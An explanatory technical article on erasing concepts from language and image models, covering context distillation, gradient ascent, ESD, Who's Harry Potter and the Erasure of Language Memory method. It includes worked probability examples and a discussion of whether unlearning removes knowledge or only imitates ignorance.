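# Self-conditioned ignorance targets for concept erasure in language models

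## What it means to train a model towards its own ignorance

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may want this because a person has a legal right to have private details deleted, a publisher objects to a model reciting its books, or some technical knowledge could help someone build a weapon. It is usually called concept erasure when the model must forget a whole subject, such as the Harry Potter novels, rather than a fixed list of documents.

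Some erasure methods train a model on its own predictions. The developer gets the model to answer as though it did not know the concept, usually by placing an instruction before the question, and records its predictions. The developer then trains a copy of the model, without the instruction, to match these predictions, which are called a self-conditioned ignorance target. For example, *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses an instruction that the model has unlearned the Harry Potter series and should respond "as if you never knew about it". The frozen model that supplies the predictions is the teacher, and the copy being trained is the student.

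### How a prompt becomes a training target

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary fits as the next one. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if only three tokens could follow the text "The name of Harry Potter's best friend is", logits of 3.0 for "Ron", 1.3 for "Ronald" and 0.2 for "Tom" would give probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

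Using a model does not alter its weights, the numbers that training sets. But each prediction depends on all the text so far, so a prompt can change the logits a great deal. Suppose a sentence in front explains that the writer has never heard of Harry Potter, and the logits become 0.5, 0.2 and 2.0. The probabilities are now 0.16, 0.12 and 0.72, and "Tom" leads because it is a common English name. (The numbers are invented.)

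To train this shift into the weights, a developer needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities p lie from the teacher's probabilities q. Cross-entropy is the usual one:

H(q, p) = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

With the teacher's prompted probabilities as q and the student's unprompted ones as p, the cross-entropy is 2.42. A perfect copy of the teacher would still score 0.78, because the teacher's own prediction is uncertain. The excess, 1.64, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), which reaches zero only when the student agrees with the teacher on every token. Putting the teacher first, as here, penalises the student most for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely. Reversing the order would instead penalise it for favouring tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely.

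Training one model to match the probabilities of another is called distillation. Classical distillation starts from two models with different weights. In context distillation, as Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, explain, teacher and student start out identical and differ only in the text they receive. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the technique at the AI company Anthropic. They had a prompt of 4,600 words, made up of 14 fictional conversations, that got a model to act as a polite and accurate assistant, and they wanted the effect without the cost of processing the prompt each time. Their loss was

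L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where p₀ is the original model, C the prompt, X ordinary text and p_θ the student. Training on the text of the prompt would have done something else. A model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list (given further training on it) does not expect 64 out of nowhere, although it will pick up the counting once a list has begun. Context distillation copies the expectation that the prompt creates.

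The trained model does not fully match the prompted one. In Askell and colleagues' comparison, contractors preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. Snell and colleagues found a larger gap on a set of language tasks scored by overlap with a reference answer. The teacher scored 43.4 with its instructions, while the student scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after, so training reproduced about three quarters of the prompt's effect. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a newer form in which the student writes its own answers and is trained to match the prompted teacher on them, because those are the texts it will meet in use.

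Many methods train only a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the original weight matrix, which stays fixed. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-4 adapter for it holds 32,768. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) uses adapters to store the effect of a whole document. Adapters are attractive for erasure because a small change in a few layers may leave unrelated abilities alone.

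### Why unlearning needs a target

The oldest method, gradient ascent, uses no teacher. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more likely, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set, the texts or questions about the concept to be erased, less likely. This specifies only what the model should avoid. In the example above, suppose training pushes down the logit of "Ron" until its probability is nearly zero. Softmax redistributes the freed 0.80 among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, so "Ronald" rises to 0.75 and "Tom" to 0.25. The model still retains the fact and has only stopped using one spelling of the name. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, warn that the probability may move to a synonym in this way and leave the prediction as sharp as before.

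Training a model to avoid its original answer can leave it stating the same fact in other words or producing nonsense. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent, to a small Llama model trained on facts about invented authors. For one author who writes in English, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English." Plain gradient ascent, on a question about another author's parents, made the model repeat the word "always", and the standard forgetting scores rated this second reply as perfect.

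One problem with gradient ascent is that it has no stopping point, since a higher loss always counts as better. *H2DF* (2026) addresses this by easing off the ascent once the loss on an answer enters a range taken from comparable examples that the model never trained on. This gives each answer a target loss but doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

Other methods disturb the network's activations, the intermediate values between its layers. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that text about the concept produces activations that point in a random direction. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) measured the fluency of the resulting text by its perplexity, which is how poorly a second model predicts the text. Perplexity rose from 6.0 to 24.8 on Zephyr-7B, which in practice means near-gibberish.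 It fell on Llama-3-8B, so the damage is not inevitable. Still, the random direction is unrelated to what an uninformed writer would say, so any fluency that survives is due to chance.

With a fixed refusal, the developer trains the model to answer "I don't know" to every question about the concept. The reply is fluent, but it doesn't show whether the information is still in the weights. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for models that always abstain when asked about a person.

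The natural standard for unlearning is a model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. If A is the training procedure, D the training data and F the forget set, this retrained model is A(D without F). *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls producing this model exact unlearning, and trying to get close to it without retraining approximate unlearning. By this standard, reproducing less of the forget set is not always better. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) scores models on word-for-word reproduction of news articles in a forget set. The original model scores 58.4, and the retrained model still scores 20.8 because some phrases are guessable. Gradient ascent lowers the score to 0.0, well below the retrained model's, and also lowers the score for knowledge of the articles the model should have kept from 55.2 to 0.0.

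Retraining a large model from scratch is rarely affordable, and to remove a concept this way, a developer would also need a list of the documents to leave out, which nobody has. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a request to forget Stephen King. Someone has to decide whether it covers his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. They conclude that "unlearning" should mean only the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, judged against retraining, and that erasing an entity or a body of knowledge is a different problem. They make a good case for restricting the word, but a developer who wants to erase Harry Potter still has to choose what the model will say when a user mentions Hogwarts.

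A self-conditioned ignorance target substitutes for the missing model. Gandikota and colleagues argue that earlier methods had no clear target for the changed behaviour. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), builds one from the contrast between a novice prompt and an expert prompt. Conditioning can also be done by changing the model's internals. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) makes its teacher by flattening the attention mechanism, which weakens the word associations that factual recall depends on. Either kind of target takes little compute to produce, since the model already exists, and can be produced for any question the developer can write down.

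A self-conditioned target isn't guaranteed to match the predictions of a model retrained without the knowledge. The teacher predicts how an ignorant writer would continue, but the knowledge is still in its weights. In the invented example, the prompted teacher gave "Ron" and "Ronald" a combined probability of 0.28, probably more than a model never trained on the books would give. A target can also make the correct answer too unlikely. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) trained small models on the birth cities of invented people. A version of GPT-2 that had never learned a given person's city gave the correct one an average log-probability of −9.0. Versions that had learned the cities and then unlearned them with NPO averaged between −28 and −46, far too low to be explained by ignorance.

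### Removal and imitation

Training a model towards its own ignorance can remove knowledge or only teach the model to imitate ignorance, and the outputs can look the same in both cases. Knowledge has been removed if recovering it from the weights is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. This comparison is needed because any model will learn about Hogwarts if trained on the Harry Potter books. If the model only imitates ignorance, its output looks uninformed but the knowledge can still be recovered from the weights or activations.

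Kaleem built a pure case of imitation by freezing a model's lower layers during unlearning, so that whatever those layers encoded about the facts had to stay. Its answers were almost impossible to tell from those of the model that was never taught the facts, scoring 0.52 to 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. The models were tiny by current standards and each fact was a single word, but that hardly matters here because one counterexample is enough to show that uninformed answers do not prove the facts were removed.

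Any claim for an ignorance target therefore depends on three separate questions.

- **Is the teacher ignorant?** A teacher can decline a question and still favour the true answer word by word once that answer has begun, a problem that Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, set out to measure.
- **Does the student match the teacher beyond the training inputs?** Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform a different task for each index number in the prompt. When each number always came with its own kind of text, the student learned to go by the text: it scored 68% with the right number and 61% with the wrong one. Mixing the texts cut the second figure to 16%. An erasure student could likewise learn to look ignorant only when a question resembles those in its training set.
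- **Do the weights still hold the knowledge?** The distillation loss compares output probabilities, so even a faithful copy of a truly ignorant teacher leaves this open. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on others.

### The recurring tests

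WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, chose questions that lie close to hazardous knowledge without containing it. One version has 4,157 questions, and later work uses 3,668. Guessing yields 25% accuracy, so erasure aims for about that level. MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions across 57 subjects, tests whether general knowledge has survived.

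TOFU reduces the compute needed for retraining. Maini and colleagues invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with the help of GPT-4, and fine-tuned a model on them. The facts appear nowhere else, so fine-tuning again without the 2, 10 or 20 authors to be forgotten produces the reference model. The weakness is that a network may store facts from a brief fine-tuning differently from facts repeated thousands of times in its original training. MUSE uses real text from news articles and the Harry Potter books, and measures verbatim recall, knowledge and privacy leakage, among other things. Gandikota and colleagues use a separate set of four-option multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter, and Zhong and colleagues extended the 100 open Harry Potter questions in MUSE to 500.

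An open question lets the model refuse, but a forced-choice test compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed answers. A model that would refuse in conversation can therefore still give the right answer the highest probability.

Linear probes and relearning tests check for knowledge that may not show in a model's answers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict the answer from the model's activations. A relearning test trains the model briefly on part of the forgotten material and measures how fast the rest returns. Kaleem retrained on half of the forgotten people, tested on the other half, and used a model that was never taught the facts for comparison. Both tests detected the knowledge in the frozen layers, but they gave different results for the ordinary unlearning methods. After NPO and RMU, probes on the larger of the two models found little or no more knowledge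 than in the never-taught model, even though the facts came back much faster than that model could learn them.

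## Earlier methods that subtract a concept from the model's own predictions

Self-conditioned ignorance targets build on two methods from 2023. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) removes a concept from an image generator, and Who's Harry Potter removes knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a language model. Both estimate what the concept contributes to the model's own prediction, subtract it, and train the model to match the result.

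### Steering an image model away from a concept

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise. At each step, it predicts which part of the current image is noise and removes some of it. A text prompt's contribution is the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Classifier-free guidance, which image generators normally use, multiplies this difference by a number above 1 so that the picture fits the prompt more closely.

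Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reversed the sign, so that the concept's name steers the picture away from the concept. They train a copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion to match this target:

ε_θ(xₜ, c, t) ← ε₀(xₜ, t) − η [ε₀(xₜ, c, t) − ε₀(xₜ, t)]

Here xₜ is the unfinished image at step t, c is the text that names the concept, and ε is the predicted noise. The subscript 0 marks the teacher and θ the student. The bracketed term is the concept's contribution, and η sets how much of it to subtract. Suppose that at one point in the image the teacher predicts 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The contribution is 0.3, so with η = 1 the student learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for that prompt.

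The formula comes from a statement about probabilities:

P_θ(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

The student should produce each image x in proportion to its original probability divided by P₀(c | x)^η, where P₀(c | x) is the probability that the image is an example of the concept c. If η is 1, an image with a 0.9 chance of being a Van Gogh becomes 90 times less likely relative to one with a 0.01 chance. By Bayes' rule, P₀(c | x) is proportional to the image's probability with the prompt divided by its probability without the prompt. Taking logarithms turns these divisions into subtractions. The gradient of the log-probability is, up to a scaling factor, the noise that the model predicts, so the training target can be computed from the model's own noise predictions.

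The method needs only the concept's name, not images. At each of 1,000 training steps, the student generates a partly finished picture from the prompt, and the teacher predicts the noise in it with and without the prompt. Training then moves the student's prediction towards the target. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, and suits erasing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits erasing a concept that can appear when the prompt doesn't mention it.

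In a study of five modern artists' styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image came from the same artist as five real works. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, and ESD-x lowered this to 1.12. The researchers also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, with ESD-u and checked the results with an image classifier. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2% before erasure. Its accuracy on the other nine kinds also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. When the erased object was a church, the classifier still found one in 54.2% of pictures, and training tended to remove the crosses but leave the building.

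A model that had never seen a Van Gogh would presumably treat the name like a random string of letters, and its prediction would stay close to the one with no prompt, which corresponds to η = 0. ESD's derivation isn't based on such a model. ESD goes past η = 0, and the developer has to decide how far. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and cut accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and cut accuracy by 34%. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) reports better removal with a different target and suggests that negative guidance was the wrong distribution to aim for. ESD is still a standard comparison, for example in *FlowErase-RL* (2026).

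### Avoiding a concept or losing it

According to the ESD paper, a user cannot circumvent erasure from the weights, even with full access to the model. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025), which Gandikota co-authored, tested this claim on ten objects and three art styles. It distinguishes two ways a model can stop drawing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads to the concept, but the model could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model has become unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

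Several of their probes try to recover the concept without changing the weights. Textual inversion searches for an input vector that makes the erased model reproduce example images. Diffusion completion runs the original model for the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model for the rest. A noise probe adds noise to the image at every step, so that generation explores more widely, and keeps the result that best matches the concept. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept.

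| Test | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Textual inversion | 65.9% | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Diffusion completion | 54.8% | 36.9% | 3.2% |
| Noise probe | 30.7% | 27.7% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated concepts (higher is better) | 71.3% | 70.4% | 52.2% |

Lu and colleagues therefore class ESD as avoidance. Its derivation starts by making images of the concept unlikely in general, but the training loss applies only to the student's prediction when the prompt names the concept. If a different input vector produces the same images, the training leaves the model's response to it at least partly unchanged.

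The evidence has gaps. Lu and colleagues trained ESD for 200 steps instead of the original 1,000, although at twice the learning rate. They also had no comparison model that had never seen the concepts, so they couldn't tell whether the input search only recovered what the model had kept or also taught it something new. The low scores for gradient ascent show that the search doesn't succeed on every network, but gradient ascent also did far more damage to unrelated concepts. It didn't remove concepts completely either, since the noise probe sometimes brought one back after both of the researchers' input searches had failed.

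### Replacing Harry Potter with generic text

ESD can compare predictions with and without a prompt, but a language model processing a page of Harry Potter has no second prediction to compare, because the concept runs through the text itself. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) tries to construct one, called the generic prediction, which is what a model that had never trained on the books would predict for each token in them. Gradient ascent cannot produce this prediction. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is".

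Their first idea was to train the model further on the books and see what changed. The resulting "reinforced" model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing before it mentions Harry Potter. Tokens whose logits rise during this training probably belong to the books, so the method lowers them:

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of logits. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula penalises only tokens that the extra training made more likely. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5, so the formula subtracts five times the increase.

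This often fails when the original model already gives the answer nearly all the probability, as it does with "Ron" and "Hermione" after "Harry Potter's two best friends are". Further training barely raises their probabilities, which leaves little to subtract. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, each with a generic replacement. "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball", and "Ron" becomes "Tom". The original model's logits on the translated passage replace v_baseline in the formula, while the reinforced model still receives the passage as published.

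One sentence in Eldan and Russinovich's training data has Hermione "clutching at Ron". The table shows how the method might choose a replacement for "Ron". The logits are invented, but the resulting label, "her", is the one they report.

| Next token | Original model, translated text | Reinforced model, books' text | Generic logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Tom | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
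| Ron | 1.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 − 5 × 6.0 = −29.0 |

Without the dictionary, the original model might give "Ron" a logit of 6.8 in the books' own text. The subtraction would then remove only 5 × 0.2, leaving 5.8, and "Ron" would still be the top prediction.

The last step is to fine-tune the original model on the untranslated books, with the highest-scoring tokens as targets. The model learns to predict "her" after "clutching at" in the real passage. With repeated names, this training could teach the model to have a character called Harry introduce himself as Jon. To prevent this, the method leaves later appearances of a dictionary term out of the loss and lowers the logits of replacements for terms that have already appeared.

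Keeping only the highest-scoring token discards the uncertainty in the generic prediction. A distillation loss would have trained the model on the whole distribution. After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to effectively zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour on Llama-2-7B, which took 184,000 GPU-hours to train. Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with a score called Familiarity, which counts signs of the books in the model's continuations of 300 prompts. Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and scores on general benchmarks dropped by at most about 0.03. The dictionary alone could reach the same Familiarity with somewhat lower benchmark scores, whereas the reinforced model alone left basic facts such as the names of Harry's friends in place.

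### Later tests and a rebuilt target

Eldan and Russinovich released their model and invited others to look for knowledge that remained in it. Lynch, Guo and colleagues tested it in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). In their own run of the Familiarity test, the model scored 0.09, 77% below the original Llama. Its score also stayed below the original model's in Spanish and Russian, although *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of a model answering correctly in Russian after Harry Potter unlearning. Familiarity rose modestly when a prompt asked for help remembering books that a grandmother used to read aloud, and also rose when the prompt included a summary of the series.

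Results changed much more when Lynch and colleagues tested the model on 1,239 trivia questions about the series, written by GPT-4. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short answers and only a little worse on questions with two options. To score well on Familiarity, a model has to write words peculiar to the books, which the training had taught it to avoid, but it can choose between A and B without them. Linear probes on the activations also found the answers to easy questions as accurately as in the original model, with only a small gap on hard ones.

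Lynch and colleagues' relearning test is weaker evidence that the knowledge remained than the trivia and probe results. Training on 8,000 sentences from the first three books brought Familiarity close to the original level, but those sentences make up about a tenth of the series, and the study had no model without prior knowledge of Harry Potter for comparison.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, kept the name changes but rebuilt the target around them. To make a model forget the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, they replace his name in a passage with that of a little-known or invented person and tell the model to complete the passage about that person. They then change the name back wherever the model predicts it. They do this with 20 names and average the predictions:

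p_target(y | x) = (1/20) Σᵢ pᵢ(y | x)

Here pᵢ is the prediction for the passage x with the i-th name substituted, after restoring Wattenbach's name. The idea comes from causal inference. The model's knowledge about Wattenbach influences both the input text and the predicted text, so Liu and colleagues average over other facts that might have been true of him. The student then learns to match the averaged probabilities by minimising the KL divergence.

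If the name is not changed back, the trained model can give the replacement name as an answer. When Donald Trump's name stood in for Dany Robin's, the model answered a question about Robin's birth name with Trump's. Averaging over several names makes replies such as "I don't know" more likely. With one replacement name, the student tends to learn one set of false facts, whereas twenty names produce many different birthplaces and careers, so no single answer dominates. In one comparison, GPT-4 judged that 84% of the new method's replies said the information was unavailable, against 49% for Liu and colleagues' version of Who's Harry Potter, which used name changes without the reinforced model.

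On TOFU's invented authors, the version with one replacement name matched a model retrained without the facts better than the averaged version did. The retrained model's predictions are more concentrated, while averaging gives true and false answers similar probabilities. A developer may have to choose between a model that avoids guessing and one that guesses as the retrained model does. Averaging also gave little extra protection against an attack that optimises vectors added to the question. The new method scored 75.8 and Who's Harry Potter 74.8, on a scale where 100 is the best protection.

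### What an ignorant speaker would say

ESD's target specifies only a direction away from the concept. Eldan and Russinovich asked what a model not trained on the Harry Potter books would predict, but they estimated this with a model that knew the books. They took its prediction about a boy named Jon and subtracted whatever the books make more likely. The resulting model often invents answers and states them confidently. Asked who Harry Potter is, it replied that he is "a British actor, writer, and director". *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) gives contradictory replies. One names Chris Moriarty as the author of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, while another says that no book series called Harry Potter exists.

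Liu and colleagues' averaged target comes closer to ignorance because it preserves uncertainty, but it depends on having names to swap. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that their method would work as well on textbooks, which contain fewer distinctive names and more general ideas. A list of substitutes can replace "Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", but it can't turn an explanation of genetics into one by somebody who has never studied it. A language model can write such an explanation if the preceding text establishes that the writer is a novice. Neither ESD nor Who's Harry Potter uses this ability to set its target.

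## Erasure of Language Memory: how the novice and expert prompts set the target

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) sets its target with two prefixes, one presenting a text as a novice's work and the other as an expert's. Gandikota and colleagues released the method in October 2024 and published the final paper in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their stated aim is for a model asked about an erased concept to "act like it has never heard of it".

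### A prefix as a class label

Gandikota and colleagues use a language model's next-token predictions to classify text. If a passage is much more likely after "You are an expert in Harry Potter" than after "You are a novice in Harry Potter", an expert probably wrote it. The prefix serves as a class label, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label c fits a text x:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x)

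Here P(x | c) is the probability of the text after the prefix, P(x) its probability with no prefix, and P(c) how common the label is. Suppose a sentence begins "Harry's owl is called" and only three tokens can follow, the last of them opening a phrase such as "something I can't remember". (All the probabilities in these examples are invented.)

| Next token | No prefix | Expert prefix | Novice prefix |
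|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Max | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| something | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

If experts and novices are equally common, a writer who continues with "Hedwig" is an expert with probability 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50), or 0.64. For a writer who continues with "something", the probability is 0.16.

ELM makes text that fits the novice label more likely and text that fits the expert label less likely. It multiplies the original probability of each text by the ratio of the two label probabilities, raised to a power η that sets the strength of the change:

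P_target(x) ∝ P(x) × [P(novice | x) / P(expert | x)]^η

Applying Bayes' rule to the top and bottom of the ratio introduces P(x) into both, where it cancels. It also introduces P(novice) / P(expert), which is the same for every text and so disappears when the results are rescaled to add up to 1. What remains is the ratio target:

P_target(x) ∝ P(x) × [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

The frozen model can compute every term on the right-hand side by processing the text three times, once without a prefix, once with the novice prefix and once with the expert prefix. The developer therefore needs neither a separate classifier nor a dictionary of replacements like the one in Who's Harry Potter. In logarithms, the formula has the same form as the one for image models. It adds η times the difference between the novice's and the expert's predictions (novice minus expert) to the original prediction.

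If the expert prefix changed nothing, P(x | expert) would equal P(x). With η = 1 the two would cancel, leaving P(x | novice) as the target, and training on it would be ordinary context distillation.

Distilling a novice prompt alone would be simpler, but the prompt has to name the subject, which can make words from the books more likely. Suppose that after the words "a school called", the model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.02 with no prefix. A prefix about a novice in Harry Potter might raise this to 0.10, so a student trained on that prompt would bring up Hogwarts five times as often as the original model. The expert prefix also mentions the series and might raise the probability to 0.40. The ratio of novice to expert probability is then 0.25. At η = 1, multiplying the original 0.02 by this ratio and renormalizing gives a target of about 0.003 for "Hogwarts".

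### What the exponent does to the target

The calculation for the owl starts with each token's ratio, which for "Hedwig" is 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56. With η = 1, the score for "Hedwig" is 0.80 × 0.56 = 0.44. The three tokens' scores add up to 1.46, so the target probability for "Hedwig" is 0.44 / 1.46 = 0.30. The same steps give the other entries.

| Next token | Novice ÷ expert | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 2 | Target, η = 500 |
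|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Max | 4.00 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| something | 5.43 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Even at η = 1, the target probability of "Hedwig" is lower than the 0.50 it has under the novice prefix. The expert prefix raises the name's probability from 0.80 to 0.90, and the formula removes this increase from the prediction made without a prefix, which never included it.

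Gandikota and colleagues use η = 500. They tested several strengths on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and found that lower values had less effect on both the erased knowledge and general benchmark scores. With an exponent of 500, nearly all the probability falls on the token with the highest ratio. "Max", whose ratio is about a quarter lower than that of "something", ends up roughly 10⁶⁷ times less likely.

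Such a target extrapolates away from the expert and no longer describes a novice. Someone who doesn't know the owl's name is unsure how the sentence continues, and with the novice prefix the model likewise spreads its probability over three tokens. The target at η = 500 puts essentially all of it on one.

The original probability, the first factor in the formula, also loses nearly all its influence. Zephyr-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose "purple" has a probability of 0.00001 with no prefix and with the expert prefix, and 0.00006 with the novice prefix. Its ratio is 6, slightly above the 5.43 of "something". At η = 2 its target probability is still less than 0.0001, but at η = 500 it takes nearly all the probability, and the model learns to give "purple" as the name of Harry's owl. The ratios of rare tokens depend on tiny probabilities,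 which training does little to make accurate. This may be why Zephyr-7B wrote gibberish about erased concepts when Gandikota and colleagues trained it without a separate loss for fluency.

A lower exponent would make the target more sensitive to the wording of the prompts. Gandikota and colleagues give "novice in bioweapons" and "expert in biology" as examples of numerator prefixes for erasing bioweapons knowledge. The second doesn't describe ignorance, since a biologist knows much that is relevant to bioweapons. A similar choice for Harry Potter would be an expert in English literature, who might well know the owl's name. If that prefix gave "Hedwig" 0.86, "Max" 0.04 and "something" 0.10, the target at η = 1 would give "Hedwig" 0.73, compared with 0.30 for the novice prefix. At η = 500, both prefixes would put all the probability on "something". The large exponent makes the wording matter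 less because only the token with the highest ratio counts, but this also discards most of the information a novice prompt provides.

### One token at a time

The derivation above applies Bayes' rule to x as a whole text, but training requires a probability for each next token. Applying the formula to the three next-token distributions and rescaling the result at each position, as in the owl example, gives a different target from the whole-text derivation.

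Suppose a text can continue with either a sentence about the owl's name or one about the weather, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5 with or without a prefix. The prefixes don't change the probability of any word in the weather sentence, so its scores add up to 1. The owl sentence's scores add up to 1.46 at η = 1. A target for whole texts keeps these totals, so the owl sentence gets a probability of 1.46 / 2.46, or 0.59. At η = 2 its total is 5.47, and the probability rises to 0.85. The token-by-token target rescales both totals to 1, so each sentence keeps its probability of 0.5.

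The exact target would therefore steer the model towards subjects on which a writer can show ignorance, because such text best fits the novice label. The token-by-token target doesn't account for where a token leads. It lowers the probability of "Hedwig" when the name is a possible next word, but it doesn't adjust the probabilities of earlier words in the sentence according to whether they lead to the name.

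A developer could not compute the exact target, because that would require summing the scores of every possible continuation. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ continuations of 20 tokens. The shortcut is reasonable, but it weakens the theoretical claim. Gandikota and colleagues describe the objective as coherent text that the model itself would not classify as showing knowledge of the concept. The derivation supports this for whole texts, but the model is trained to match a sequence of separate next-token targets.

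### Training the target into the weights

A developer could apply the ratio each time the model writes a token and leave the weights alone. Gandikota and colleagues point to earlier methods that use similar ratios in this way, including DeRa, which adjusts the strength of a model's alignment training while it generates text. However, this would mean running the model three times for every token, and anyone with a copy of the weights could skip the extra step. ELM instead trains a student with three losses, which correspond to its three goals of innocence (no trace of the erased knowledge), specificity (unrelated abilities preserved) and seamlessness (fluent text when the concept comes up):

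L = λ₁ L_erase + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_fluency

The weights λ set how much each loss counts.

The erase loss uses passages about the concept. For Harry Potter, these are 3,000 extracts from the novels, each at most 700 characters long. The frozen teacher processes each extract once without a prefix and once with each of the two prefixes, and the three predictions together determine a ratio target at every position. The student processes the extract without a prefix and is trained with a cross-entropy loss to match these targets. For the WMDP subjects, Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 texts on biology and 1,000 on computer security.

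Real passages often repeat names, which causes a difficulty. If an extract has already introduced an owl called Hedwig, a reader who has never heard of Harry Potter can still predict the name when the owl returns. Suppose "Hedwig" has a probability of 0.90 with no prefix, 0.92 with the expert prefix and 0.88 with the novice prefix, and the only alternative is "it". At η = 1 the target for "Hedwig" is 0.85, so the student would keep copying the name. At η = 500 the target gives "it" a probability close to 1, because such a large η magnifies even a slight difference between the prefixes. The student would learn to avoid a name that the passage has just supplied, which is a failure to read rather than ignorance of the books. Eldan and Russinovich had met a similar problem and left later appearances of their dictionary terms out of the loss.

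The retain loss limits damage to other knowledge. A model's knowledge of one subject overlaps with its knowledge of others, so a change that suppresses knowledge of Hogwarts may also affect what the model says about boarding schools. On texts about safe subjects, the student learns to match the predictions the original model makes without any prefix.

The fluency loss trains the student on text that the erase loss does not cover. In the extracts, the student always predicts the next token after words by an author who knows the story. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier words, such as "Harry's owl is called something", which do not appear in the novels. The teacher therefore writes a new continuation by applying the ratio target at each token, and the student trains to match the target at each of these tokens. This resembles the newer form of context distillation in which the student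 trains on its own answers, except that here the teacher writes them.

ELM changes only a small part of the network. For Zephyr-7B, Gandikota and colleagues attach rank-4 adapters to layers 4 to 7 of the model's 32 layers. A rank-4 adapter can change its matrix's output in only four directions. With adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix in the four layers, training adjusts about 1.3 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model's total.

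They chose these settings by comparing results. Adapters in early layers erased the concept more effectively than those in later layers. This fits earlier research that located much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward parts of its early and middle layers. The adapters' rank made no clear difference, so they chose a small one.

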